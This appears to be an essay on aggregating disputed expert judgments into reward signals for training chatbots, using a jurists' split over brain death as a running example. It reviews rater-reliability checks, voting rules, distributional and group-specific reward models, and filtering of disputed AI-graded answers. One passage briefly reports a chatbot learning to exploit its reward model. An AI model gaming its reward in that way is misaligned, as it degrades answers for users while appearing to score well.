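In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians graded the answer. If they disagree, there is no majority, and nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or holds a view that a third of the profession shares.

Two graders can also agree on a question that experts dispute. Suppose a panel has six jurists who follow Amman and three who follow Makkah, and a developer picks two of the nine at random to mark the answer to the son's question. Of the 36 possible pairs, 18 have one jurist from each side. The other 18 agree, so the question looks settled half the time.

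The overall split rate can't distinguish reasonable disagreement from error, because very different panels can produce the same rate. If one member in nine dissented on every question, random pairs would split 22% of the time. The rate would be the same if the panel divided six to three on 44% of the questions and agreed on the rest. The first panel might have nine members who each make occasional mistakes, while the second might have two schools of thought. A developer who had all nine marks for each question could easily tell these panels apart.

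### Asking the same person twice

No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate a physician's settled view from a passing one. Researchers in other fields have tested this and found that experts often disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies months after first diagnosing them. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with atypia, cells that look abnormal without being cancerous. If panel members agree with themselves only 53% of the time, that inconsistency is enough to explain their disagreement with one another.

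The length of the delay matters. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, agreement between repeated readings of the same breast scans, measured by kappa, was 0.77 after one month and 0.56 after three. People may remember their earlier answers if the gap is short, and may have changed their minds for good reasons if it is long.

How far a rating moves also matters. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a person who graded camera images by how much cloud hid the view, then regraded 232 of them three months later and changed 54% of the labels. However, 94% of the images that received a visibility grade both times stayed within one grade of the original. The grader was unsure about the boundaries between grades, not about what the pictures showed. A jurist who moves from 6 to 7 on a nine-point scale has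 made a similarly small change, whereas moving from "dead" to "not yet dead" changes her ruling.

Repeat rating catches slips but not mistaken beliefs that a panel member holds consistently. A member who learned from a faulty review that the Amman council required the heart to stop before death could be declared will give the same wrong answer every three months until a colleague shows her the resolution. The panel has to know why she gave the answer to find that kind of error.

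### What reasons can show

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people read 500 pairs of sentences and labelled whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, writing a one-sentence reason for each label as they chose it. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the person who chose it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it.

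According to the first sentence of one pair, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint. According to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5, but later rejected her own reason, presumably because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of her three colleagues still accepted it, so a majority vote on that reason would have kept her label after she had given it up.

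The annotators stood by 89% of the reasons they had given for their labels. Removing the labels they withdrew raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, but this is partly circular, since discarding what other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. Even after annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, each pair of sentences had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one annotator still defended.

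The reasons people give can also show that they saw the same thing but drew the line in different places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines online posts whose raters highlighted the words that mattered to their decision. Raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for raters who agreed, so careless reading is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

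Some apparent disagreements disappear once people see one another's answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their differing answers. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked which differing answers could both be right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining differences, a rater disagreed with a colleague but still thought the colleague's reading was valid.

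### When experts can't explain their own scores

Experts' written reasons are useful only if they are the reasons behind their judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' explanations would help a model imitate them. Nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples. The researchers then edited a limited part of a small language model to make it score like each expert.

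Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model worse at matching the scores of seven of the nine experts. It made no difference for one expert and improved matching by two percentage points for another. In the worst case, exact matches fell from 32% to 18%. With the experts' reasoning added too, the model still matched seven of the nine less often than it had with the background information alone.

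The experts may rely on things they can't put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may describe how they thought they should judge, or how they had come to judge since, rather than how they originally scored. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although the others had moved by just one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. Another possible explanation is that the model was bad at using long instructions. The researchers tested only one model, with one editing technique.

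Physicians' stated standards for a good answer also differ from the answers they write. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues had physicians answer 285 medical questions and other physicians grade the answers against rubrics of 30 criteria. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria. This doesn't mean the answers were bad, because AI models had also scored poorly on these questions and few doctors would cover 30 points in a reply.

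This is a reason for a panel to collect a sentence of explanation with each mark, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, rather than months later. A developer can also check whether an explanation predicts the panelist's other marks. If a jurist writes that only heartbeat and breathing matter, she should reject every answer that calls a patient dead while his heart beats. If she accepts any of them, she has either made a mistake or left something out of her explanation.

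Business scores are only a rough guide to moral judgments. The qualities that required outside knowledge or a sense of what matters were the hardest to imitate (exact matches averaged 4% for innovativeness and 36% for technical validity), which suggests that moral questions would be hard too. But someone who scores a business idea is partly predicting events and never has to state a principle. A jurist has to derive her ruling from texts her colleagues can read, so her stated reason is part of the ruling and probably a better guide to her marks. The ethicist who thinks an answer is too blunt for a grieving son is more like the business experts, because she may be right without being able to say where bluntness begins.

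### The Dawid-Skene model

Developers who collect many marks often estimate each rater's reliability from the marks alone, without using the raters' reasons. The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated how often clinicians recorded something wrongly about a patient when nobody knew the true entry. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as *AGORA* (2026) does for its new way to pool the verdicts of AI judges.

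*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) aptly calls this method "a popularity contest for labels". The method starts by treating the most common answer to each question as correct. It scores raters by how often their answers match these, then recalculates the correct answers, giving more weight to high scorers. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy, *a*. For a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, the odds that "yes" is correct are

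odds = product of a / (1 − a) for everyone who said yes × product of (1 − a) / a for everyone who said no

Suppose the nine jurists mark twenty answers about dying patients as acceptable or not. The six who follow Amman and the three who follow Makkah agree on eight answers and split on the other twelve. Each of the six also makes one careless slip, each on a different answer, and the three make none. The majority verdict is still the Amman verdict on all twenty, so scoring jurists by how often they match the majority gives the three who made no slips the lowest scores, at 8 out of 20 (40%) each, compared with 19 out of 20 (95%) for each of the six.

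When all six accept an answer and all three reject it, each acceptance multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the six together bring them to about 47 million to one. Each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The three score below 50%, so their rejections count in favour of the answer and together raise the odds by another factor of 3.4. If they had accepted it, they would have lowered the odds by the same factor. The new verdicts are the same as the old ones, so the calculation stops.

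If the blocs had split on only five of the twenty answers, the three would have scored 75%, and their objections would have counted against the majority. But dividing odds of 47 million to one by 27 makes no practical difference. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so its numbers would differ, but it also estimates accuracy from agreement.

The model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If six jurists follow the same resolution, the model in effect counts that resolution six times. The model works better when one correct answer exists and raters make different mistakes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for those conditions, where it outperforms a simple majority.

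Even on medical questions, the minority may be the people to listen to. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes 13 British and Irish breast pathologists who judged ten difficult slides before and after two meetings. On one slide, ten of them saw atypia and three did not. After the meetings, three saw it and six did not. Some had stopped attending, but at least three must have changed their minds. Scoring the pathologists by their agreement with the majority before the meetings would have marked down the three whose view later prevailed. On another slide, a split of nine to four became eleven to none, and on a third, seven to six became five to four.

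### Testing whether there is one answer

Anthropologists often ask people about their culture without knowing the correct answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a method for this called cultural consensus analysis. It also infers how much each person knows from how much they agree with the others, but it first checks whether one set of answers could fit everybody.

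The check starts with how often each pair of people agrees. If two people give the same answer to a share *m* of yes-or-no questions, their agreement score, corrected for guessing, is 2m − 1, which is 0 for two people who guess and 1 for two who always match. If there is a single set of correct answers and people differ only in how much of it they know, the score should be close to the product of the shares they know. For example, someone who knows 80% of the answers and someone who knows 50% should score about 0.4. The product can't be negative, so a clearly negative score suggests that the two aren't drawing on the same set of answers.

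Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then looks for one score per person, the first factor, that reproduces the whole table of pairs. The data pass if all these scores are positive and the first factor is several times as large as the second. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 general knowledge questions. The first factor was five times as large as the second, and the estimates of what each student knew had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores on the questions. The method recovered the right answer to 39 questions and missed the other because most of the students wrongly believed that Burton was the star of *Spartacus*.

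The nine jurists fail this check. An Amman jurist and a Makkah jurist give the same mark to 8 of 20 answers, so their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Without the slips, the first factor has size 6.2 and the second 2.8, and the two blocs' scores have opposite signs. Applied to the same marks, the Dawid-Skene model would identify three bad raters, and consensus analysis would show that no single set of answers fits the panel.

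A failed check doesn't prove that both blocs are reasonable, because three people who had all read the same faulty review would produce the same pattern. A panel can also pass the check while still split on some questions. If the jurists mark a hundred answers and split along the same lines on ten, the first factor is ten times as large as the second, so the data pass easily and the Makkah jurists merely look less knowledgeable. To avoid this, a developer should run the check separately for each topic, such as death and dying. The developer shouldn't choose only the questions that split the panel, because selecting for disagreement can make random slips look like a dispute.

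*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) warns that the analysis may give different knowledge scores to people who know equally much, and offers a test for whether the differences are real. Later versions of the method can estimate several sets of answers at once, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) explains, so a developer could check whether two sets fit the jurists' responses better than one.

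### An order for the checks

Panel members should first get any missing facts, because supplying them takes little effort and the HealthBench results suggest that it resolves some disagreements. For the son's question, every member should have the full text of both rulings, and the panel can divide the question into cases by which tests the doctors did, as a RAND/UCLA panel would.

Members should then rate a sample of the questions again after a month or more, in a new order and without seeing their earlier marks. The sample should include questions on which everyone agreed, since a slip can hide a disagreement as easily as create one. Members should also reread their own original reasons, mixed in with their colleagues', and withdraw any they no longer accept. People may differ in how readily they do this, so a member who never withdraws a reason isn't necessarily the most reliable. *From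 Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the sentence-pair data and found that whether people stood by their labels on review depended much more on the person than on the sentences.

After removing the slips, the developer can look for stable blocs, meaning members who consistently vote together. This requires the same people to mark many of the same questions, which rarely happens in benchmarks with two graders per answer. If the same three members dissent together whenever the topic is death, they probably share a view or a source. Dissent that comes from a different member each time is probably due to noise or a badly worded criterion. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters in this way using only anonymous codes and the labels each rater gave. Chew and colleagues suggest also checking which members repeatedly accept each other's reasons, after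 adjusting for lenient judges and hard questions.

Where raters disagree is another clue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. Raters confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch, because speakers often criticise indirectly. In the later batches, they confused every pair of labels, a sign that they had stopped paying attention. A panel whose disagreements spread across unrelated criteria late in the day probably needs a rest, because the cause is more likely to be fatigue than reasonable disagreement.

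Blocs don't show up in the answers to a single question. For that case, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. A jurist who rejects the Amman ruling but correctly predicts that six of her colleagues will accept it at least knows what she is rejecting, while one who expects everybody to agree with her may have missed something.

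Finally, each bloc should write out its reasons, and the other should check them for false statements, misquotations and missing sources. The checkers don't have to find the reasons convincing. If a bloc's case depends on the claim that the Amman council required the heart to stop, the text of the resolution shows that this is false, and the bloc should rate again. If it depends on the maxim that doubt doesn't remove certainty, an Amman jurist can confirm that the maxim is genuine and that her colleague has applied it competently, and still reject the conclusion. A developer then has good grounds to treat the split as reasonable disagreement, even if only one person holds the minority view.

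## Turning a split panel into a reward signal

Even when developers have good grounds to treat a split as reasonable, they need a score for every answer to train the model. Suppose nine experts score three answers to the son's question on a scale of 1 to 10. Answer A says his father is dead, answer B says he is not dead yet, and answer C explains where Islamic law stands and that jurists still dispute the point. Five experts follow Amman and four follow Makkah, and all nine think C is decent but not the best answer.

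| Answer | Score from each of the five | Score from each of the four | Mean | Majority contests won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| B: no | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| C: explains the dispute | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Averaging picks C. Majority voting picks A, because the same five experts prefer it to both B and C. The Borda count also picks A. This voting rule gives two points to each expert's top answer, one to the middle answer and none to the last.

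A model trained on the averages would learn to give C, although most of the panel prefers A. The argument for averaging is that when C replaces A, the five Amman jurists lose three points each while the other four experts gain six each. But this assumes that a point means the same to every expert, and averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the five jurists scored C at 1 instead of 7, its mean would drop to 3.7 and A would win.

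### What a pairwise label leaves out

Developers often ask experts to compare two answers instead of scoring them. An expert who prefers A to C gives the same label whether she would score C 7 or 2. If all nine experts thought C deserved only a 2, the comparisons would stay the same, but A would now have the highest average score.

A standard reward model learns from such labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that an expert prefers answer y to answer z:

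P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Training fits the rewards r to the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when the labels come from people who disagree, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count. If the developer instead collects numerical scores and fits the rewards by least squares, each answer's reward is its average score. By choosing which form the experts fill in, the developer therefore also chooses an aggregation rule.

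At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, changing that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers by their actual win rates. On the panel of nine, A wins 10 of its 18 comparisons, C wins 9 and B wins 8. The fitted rewards are about 0.15 for A, 0 for C and −0.15 for B.

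*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and lists several people who rediscovered it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the 2023 proof in a simpler setting. All these versions assume plentiful comparisons and a separate reward for each answer. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every answer, including ones that no expert has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers.

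The next stage of training can turn a reward gap of only 0.15 into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If the three answers start out equally likely, A's share rises from a third to 38% when β is 1 and to 95% when β is 20, so a five-to-four split could produce a chatbot that nearly always tells sons that their fathers are dead.

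Many developers discard even more information by replacing each set of labels with the majority's choice before they train the reward model, so a five-to-four vote counts the same as a nine-to-zero vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model trained this way ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

### Near-copies and tactical votes

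The Borda count also depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose the experts rank A, B and C as before, but the list also includes a second version of C that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. With four answers, a top place earns three points, and C now beats A by 18 to 15. If the extra answer is a slightly worse copy of B instead, B wins with 17 points to A's 15.

This can easily happen by accident because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives an answer less weight when many others are close to it, but it requires a definition of "close". A measure based on wording could treat opposite rulings as copies, since "he is dead" and "he is not yet dead" differ by only two words.

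Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the four Makkah jurists falsely rank C first and B second, C gets 13 points, A 10 and B 4. C, which they find acceptable, then wins instead of A, which they like least. A developer can discourage this by asking for reasons, since a jurist would have trouble explaining why she ranks her own council's ruling second.

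Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would capture some of the information that a pairwise label omits. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to get the better of two chatbot answers. Giving an amount took labellers roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices.

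Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method that uses only choices can always find the best model, because choices don't show whether correcting a dangerous medical error on one question matters more than fixing the spelling on two others. But their proof concerns one developer's priorities across questions, so it doesn't establish how to weigh one jurist's 10 against another's, and few jurists would want to put a price on a ruling about death.

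### When every criterion passes and the answer fails

A rubric lets experts judge an answer in parts, and that creates a different problem. Suppose an answer passes only if it is both accurate and respectful, and the nine experts mark it like this:

| Experts | Accurate? | Respectful? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
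| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

A developer who takes a vote on each criterion will pass the answer, although six of the nine experts would fail it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Kornhauser and Sager described it in a 1986 study of courts, and List and Pettit analyzed it mathematically in 2002. In the courtroom version, most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find him not liable. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes the same pattern in a committee deciding whether a network protocol is secure and scalable enough to use.

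*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that anything that passes a vote as a whole also passes a vote on each of its parts, but the reverse doesn't always hold. So when every criterion is required, grading by criterion is never stricter than grading whole answers, and the gap can grow with longer rubrics. With nine experts and nine criteria, for example, each expert could fail the answer on a different criterion. Every criterion would then pass by eight to one, although all nine experts think the answer should fail.

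Averaging the marks avoids the contradiction. If the two criteria have equal weight in the usual rubric sum, three experts give the answer 1.0 and six give it 0.5, which averages 0.67. Averaging each criterion first also gives 0.67. But the model receives two-thirds of the full reward for an answer that six of the nine experts would reject, because a plain sum gives credit for meeting one criterion even when both are required.

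The developer can't tell what to fix from an overall verdict alone, because the six experts who fail the answer disagree about what is wrong with it. Asking each expert to mark the criteria and then give an overall pass or fail takes little extra effort. Where the two results differ, the rubric is probably missing a rule that the experts are applying.

### What lawyers did with both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with pairwise preferences. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the answers in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, but the same group supplied both the 1,539 rubric scores and the 1,530 preferences.

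To get a correct order that didn't come from either method, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). They then checked how well each method recovered those levels. Lawyers who compared answers chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answer got the better rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Yang and colleagues also pooled the judgments on each task and measured their rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, and a typical rubric score took 4.7.

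The first pair of figures is the better guide to a single expert's judgment. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels, and pooling them turned a modest advantage in individual choices into a nearly perfect ranking.

Some of the advantage may come from length, because the better answers also tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers generated a new version of the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance is associated with length. This could reflect a bias toward longer answers, or careful legal work may take more words. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. When the researchers compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most criteria didn't capture the differences the instructions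 had created.

The study supports using pairwise comparison to find the better-made of two answers. It is weaker evidence for using comparison on A and B, because the jurists have no intended order to recover, as the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either signal. A comparison also doesn't show which criterion decided it, so a developer couldn't tell from the comparison alone whether an expert objected to the ruling or to the tone.

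### Predicting the spread of scores

A reward model can predict the distribution of experts' scores instead of a single score. This would be most useful for answers that annotators disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the scores of existing reward models and AI graders track human ratings much less closely on those answers.

The simplest version gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, which measures the spread. The chance that an expert prefers y to z is then

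P(y beats z) = Φ((r(y) − r(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. On the panel of nine, A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.5, while C has a mean of 7 and no spread at all. The formula says that 41% of experts prefer A to C, but five out of nine, or 56%, really do. A bell curve places most of the experts near 6, where there are none.

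*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty. Comparisons alone can't reveal how large the spread is, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model can use the share of experts who chose each answer, but it can represent a split only by moving the two rewards closer together, so two camps with strong views look the same as nine experts who barely prefer either answer.

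Their remedy is to ask, for each answer, whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and whether it clears a high bar τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of the judgments say that it does, the spread is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. After training on one dataset with many split votes, the best version chose the better answer on 82.1% of the items in a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.2% for the same model without the bars. When Fang and colleagues used the rewards to train a chatbot, the version with the bars stayed stable. Without them, the chatbot soon learned to exploit the reward and its answers got worse. Other AI models supplied the labels for the bars in these experiments, and another reward model marked the chatbot's answers.

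The remedy doesn't suit the panel of nine. With bars at 4 and 8, the same five of the nine experts say that A clears both, so the two shares are equal and the formula divides by zero. The formula can measure how widely scores spread around a single peak, but it can't describe two groups with nobody between them.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates the whole distribution of scores, p(r | x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x, without assuming a bell curve. The model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. It runs 32 times for each answer, producing a collection of scores that can have several peaks.

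Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Their model's predicted ratings would have to move an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a model that predicted a single score. Their model gave separate peaks for 63% of the answers that had both high and low human ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the answers on which the raters were at most one point apart, so a developer who relied on the peaks would mistake many cases of near-agreement for disputes.

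A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 74.8 on a conversation test, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the best ordinary reward model in the comparison. For that kind of training, however, Wang and colleagues reduce the distribution to its mean. The panel of nine would again give 6, 5 and 7, and the two peaks would not affect what the chatbot learned.

They also tried choosing between answers with a lower confidence bound, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved the choices very slightly, for example from 57.6% to 57.8% correct with 32 candidates. Penalizing a wide spread is sensible if it means the reward model may be wrong. But on the panel of nine, the penalty lowers A's score from 6 to 4.2 only because the experts disagree about it. A would then lose to an answer that all nine score at 4.5.

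A model can correctly predict the spread of the experts' scores and still be badly wrong about what the experts think. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a question with 20% support has the same variance as one with 80% support. Similarly, A and B have the same spread on the panel of nine, although opposite camps support them. A developer should therefore compare the whole predicted distribution with the experts' scores.

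### A separate reward for each school

If the developer knows which experts form a bloc, it can train a separate reward for each bloc. The Amman reward gives A 10, C 7 and B 1, and the Makkah reward swaps the scores for A and B. The chatbot gives a user from group g the answer y with the highest reward r_g(y), so the son gets an answer that scores 10 under his own school's reward, whichever school that is. The developer could use a validity threshold, like the Conservative rabbis' six votes, to decide which schools are large enough to have their own reward.

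The harder case is a user who belongs to several groups at once, such as a Hanafi who follows the Makkah council and lives in Britain. Training a separate model for every combination would leave very little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that learns one model for overlapping groups from a single comparison per person. They judge it by a ratio called distortion, calculated for each group k:

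distortion = (average benefit to group k from the best fixed mix of answers) / (average benefit to group k from the trained model)

A ratio of 1 means the group does as well as it would under the best policy that treats all its members alike. Brodkey and colleagues prove a limit on the ratio that holds for every group at once. The limit gets close to 1 when nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, as jurists who follow the same resolution would.

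In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mix of answers. Nash learning looks for a mix that no rival mix would beat in most comparisons. It spreads its choices when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The panel of nine has no such cycle, so Nash learning would always choose A.

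Coffee drinkers know what they like, and serving someone else a different coffee wrongs nobody. The method also requires knowing each user's groups, both during training and afterwards. If the chatbot has to guess the son's school and is right with probability p, his expected score from his own school's experts is 10p + 1 × (1 − p). That is higher than the 7 he would get from C only when p is above two-thirds. Below that, the chatbot should explain the dispute or ask him.

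Separate rewards can also teach a chatbot to tell people what it expects their community to believe. That may be what the user asked for if the question is about a religious ruling, but it would be a serious fault if the question is about a medical fact. Before using separate rewards, the developer should therefore establish that the experts disagree about values or how to read a text.

### Putting the worst-off group first

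A developer who has to give everybody the same answer can try to avoid one that any group finds terrible. The usual objective, which *Projection Optimization* (2025) connects to earlier work on "max-min" training, is to choose the model π that maximises

(the lowest average reward r_g in any group g) − β × (how far π has moved from a reference model)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the panel of nine, the lowest group score is 1 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C, so C wins. *Projection Optimization* treats this rule as the extreme case of a family of rules that give more or less weight to the groups that do badly. Another rule, between the average and the minimum, multiplies everyone's scores together, which favours answers that nobody rates very low.

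Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment is the best recent one on how the worst-off group fares, although they don't maximise that group's score directly. They aim for a good result in every group, relative to what is possible for that group. A pure max-min rule depends only on the lowest group score, so if one group will be unhappy whatever the model says, large improvements for all the others may not count. The rule also doesn't account for group size, so a single expert who counted as a group would have as much influence as the other eight together.

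Protecting the worst-off also takes more data than most developers collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, developers can't tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly and strongly divided, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough under certain assumptions.

The main danger is that the model learns to say nothing. Suppose answer D, which doesn't mention whether the father is dead, takes the place of C, and every expert gives it the same mediocre score. How good it has to be to beat A depends on the rule:

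| Rule | D beats A if all nine score it above |
|---|---|
| Average score | 6 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 4.2 |
| Product of all the scores | 3.6 |
| Score from the worst-off group | 1 |
| Majority vote or Borda count | 10, so never |

Under the max-min rule, an evasive answer that every expert scores at 2 beats an answer that five of them consider perfect but another scores below 2. If the model may vary its answers, it can give A half the time and B half the time, which earns an average of 5.5 from each group. Unless D scores more than 5.5, the rule favors telling half the sons that their fathers are dead and the other half that they aren't.

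Majority voting and the Borda count avoid this kind of blandness on the panel of nine only because one camp has five members and so decides the result. They can favour bland answers in other cases. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda count rewards answers many people find tolerable over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

### Rewarding both sides of a dispute

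If the experts' scores don't separate C from D, changing the aggregation rule won't either, but changing the criteria can. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, which score liberal and conservative arguments separately instead of on one left-to-right scale. On a single scale, an answer that develops both sides lands in the middle, and so does one that develops neither. Two scores distinguish these answers, because the first scores high on both and the second scores low on both.

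The reward is a weighted sum, and Gaebler and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weights. They raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered the reward for liberal ones by the same amount, then trained three models on the answers that now scored highest. All three moved towards conservative positions, even on political topics left out of the training. The experiment shows that changing the weights can shift a model's positions, but because the models being trained also did the grading and the initial ranking, it doesn't show that experts would agree with the scores.

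A panel of jurists could likewise use two criteria, "Explains why the Amman council counts such a patient as dead" and "Explains why the Makkah council does not". With a weight of 1 each, C could earn 2 points, A and B at most 1, and D none. Such a pair would be harmful on a question where one side is simply wrong, because the model would learn to argue for the error. The model might also learn to recite both arguments to a grieving man who needs two sentences, so the rubric should also limit length.

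### When AI graders disagree

Another approach is to give disputed answers less influence on training. In its strictest form, the developer measures how far apart the graders' ratings are and discards an answer when

(highest rating − lowest rating) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > τ

where τ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. Applied to the nine experts, this gives 1 for A and B and 0 for C. If the model has written only these three answers, C is the only one left, and the model learns nothing because there is no other answer to compare it with. If D is also on the list with nine scores of 4, the model learns to prefer C to D, but the experts' scores for A and B still count for nothing.

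Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, published the most detailed test of this idea in October 2026, with AI models as the graders. They trained a small model on medical questions and had two larger ones rate each answer against a rubric from 1 to 5. Besides the rating itself, they recorded how much probability each grader gave to every number from 1 to 5. From these probabilities they calculated an expected rating E and a variance V, and they gave each grader a confidence weight:

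c = 1 / (1 + V)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

Suppose one grader is certain that an answer deserves a 5, and the other is torn equally between 1 and 5. The first has E = 5, V = 0 and c = 1. The second has E = 3, V = 4 and c = 0.2. The reward is 0.93, whereas a plain average of the expected ratings would give 0.80, so the hesitant grader has little influence. The expected ratings differ by two points on a scale with a range of four, a gap of 0.5. This exceeds the cutoff of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues used for medicine, so this answer would be excluded from training.

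The model trained with both steps scored 0.364 on the English part of HealthBench, while the best model trained with a single grader scored 0.339. Either step alone did worse than that single grader, with a score of 0.330 for confidence weights without discarding and 0.295 for discarding without confidence weights. Averaging two graders was no better than using the stronger one alone. For example, two graders that produced scores of 0.296 and 0.338 separately produced 0.307 when averaged. On a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

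The medical result is less secure than the margin suggests. Liu and colleagues picked the cutoff by trying several values on 1,000 of HealthBench's own questions. A cutoff of 0.30 gave a score of 0.330, but 0.35 gave only 0.273, worse than discarding nothing. The sharp drop looks partly like luck. But the method still came first when a model from a different family marked the answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that discarding disputed answers could remove cases where one grader correctly noticed a danger the other missed.

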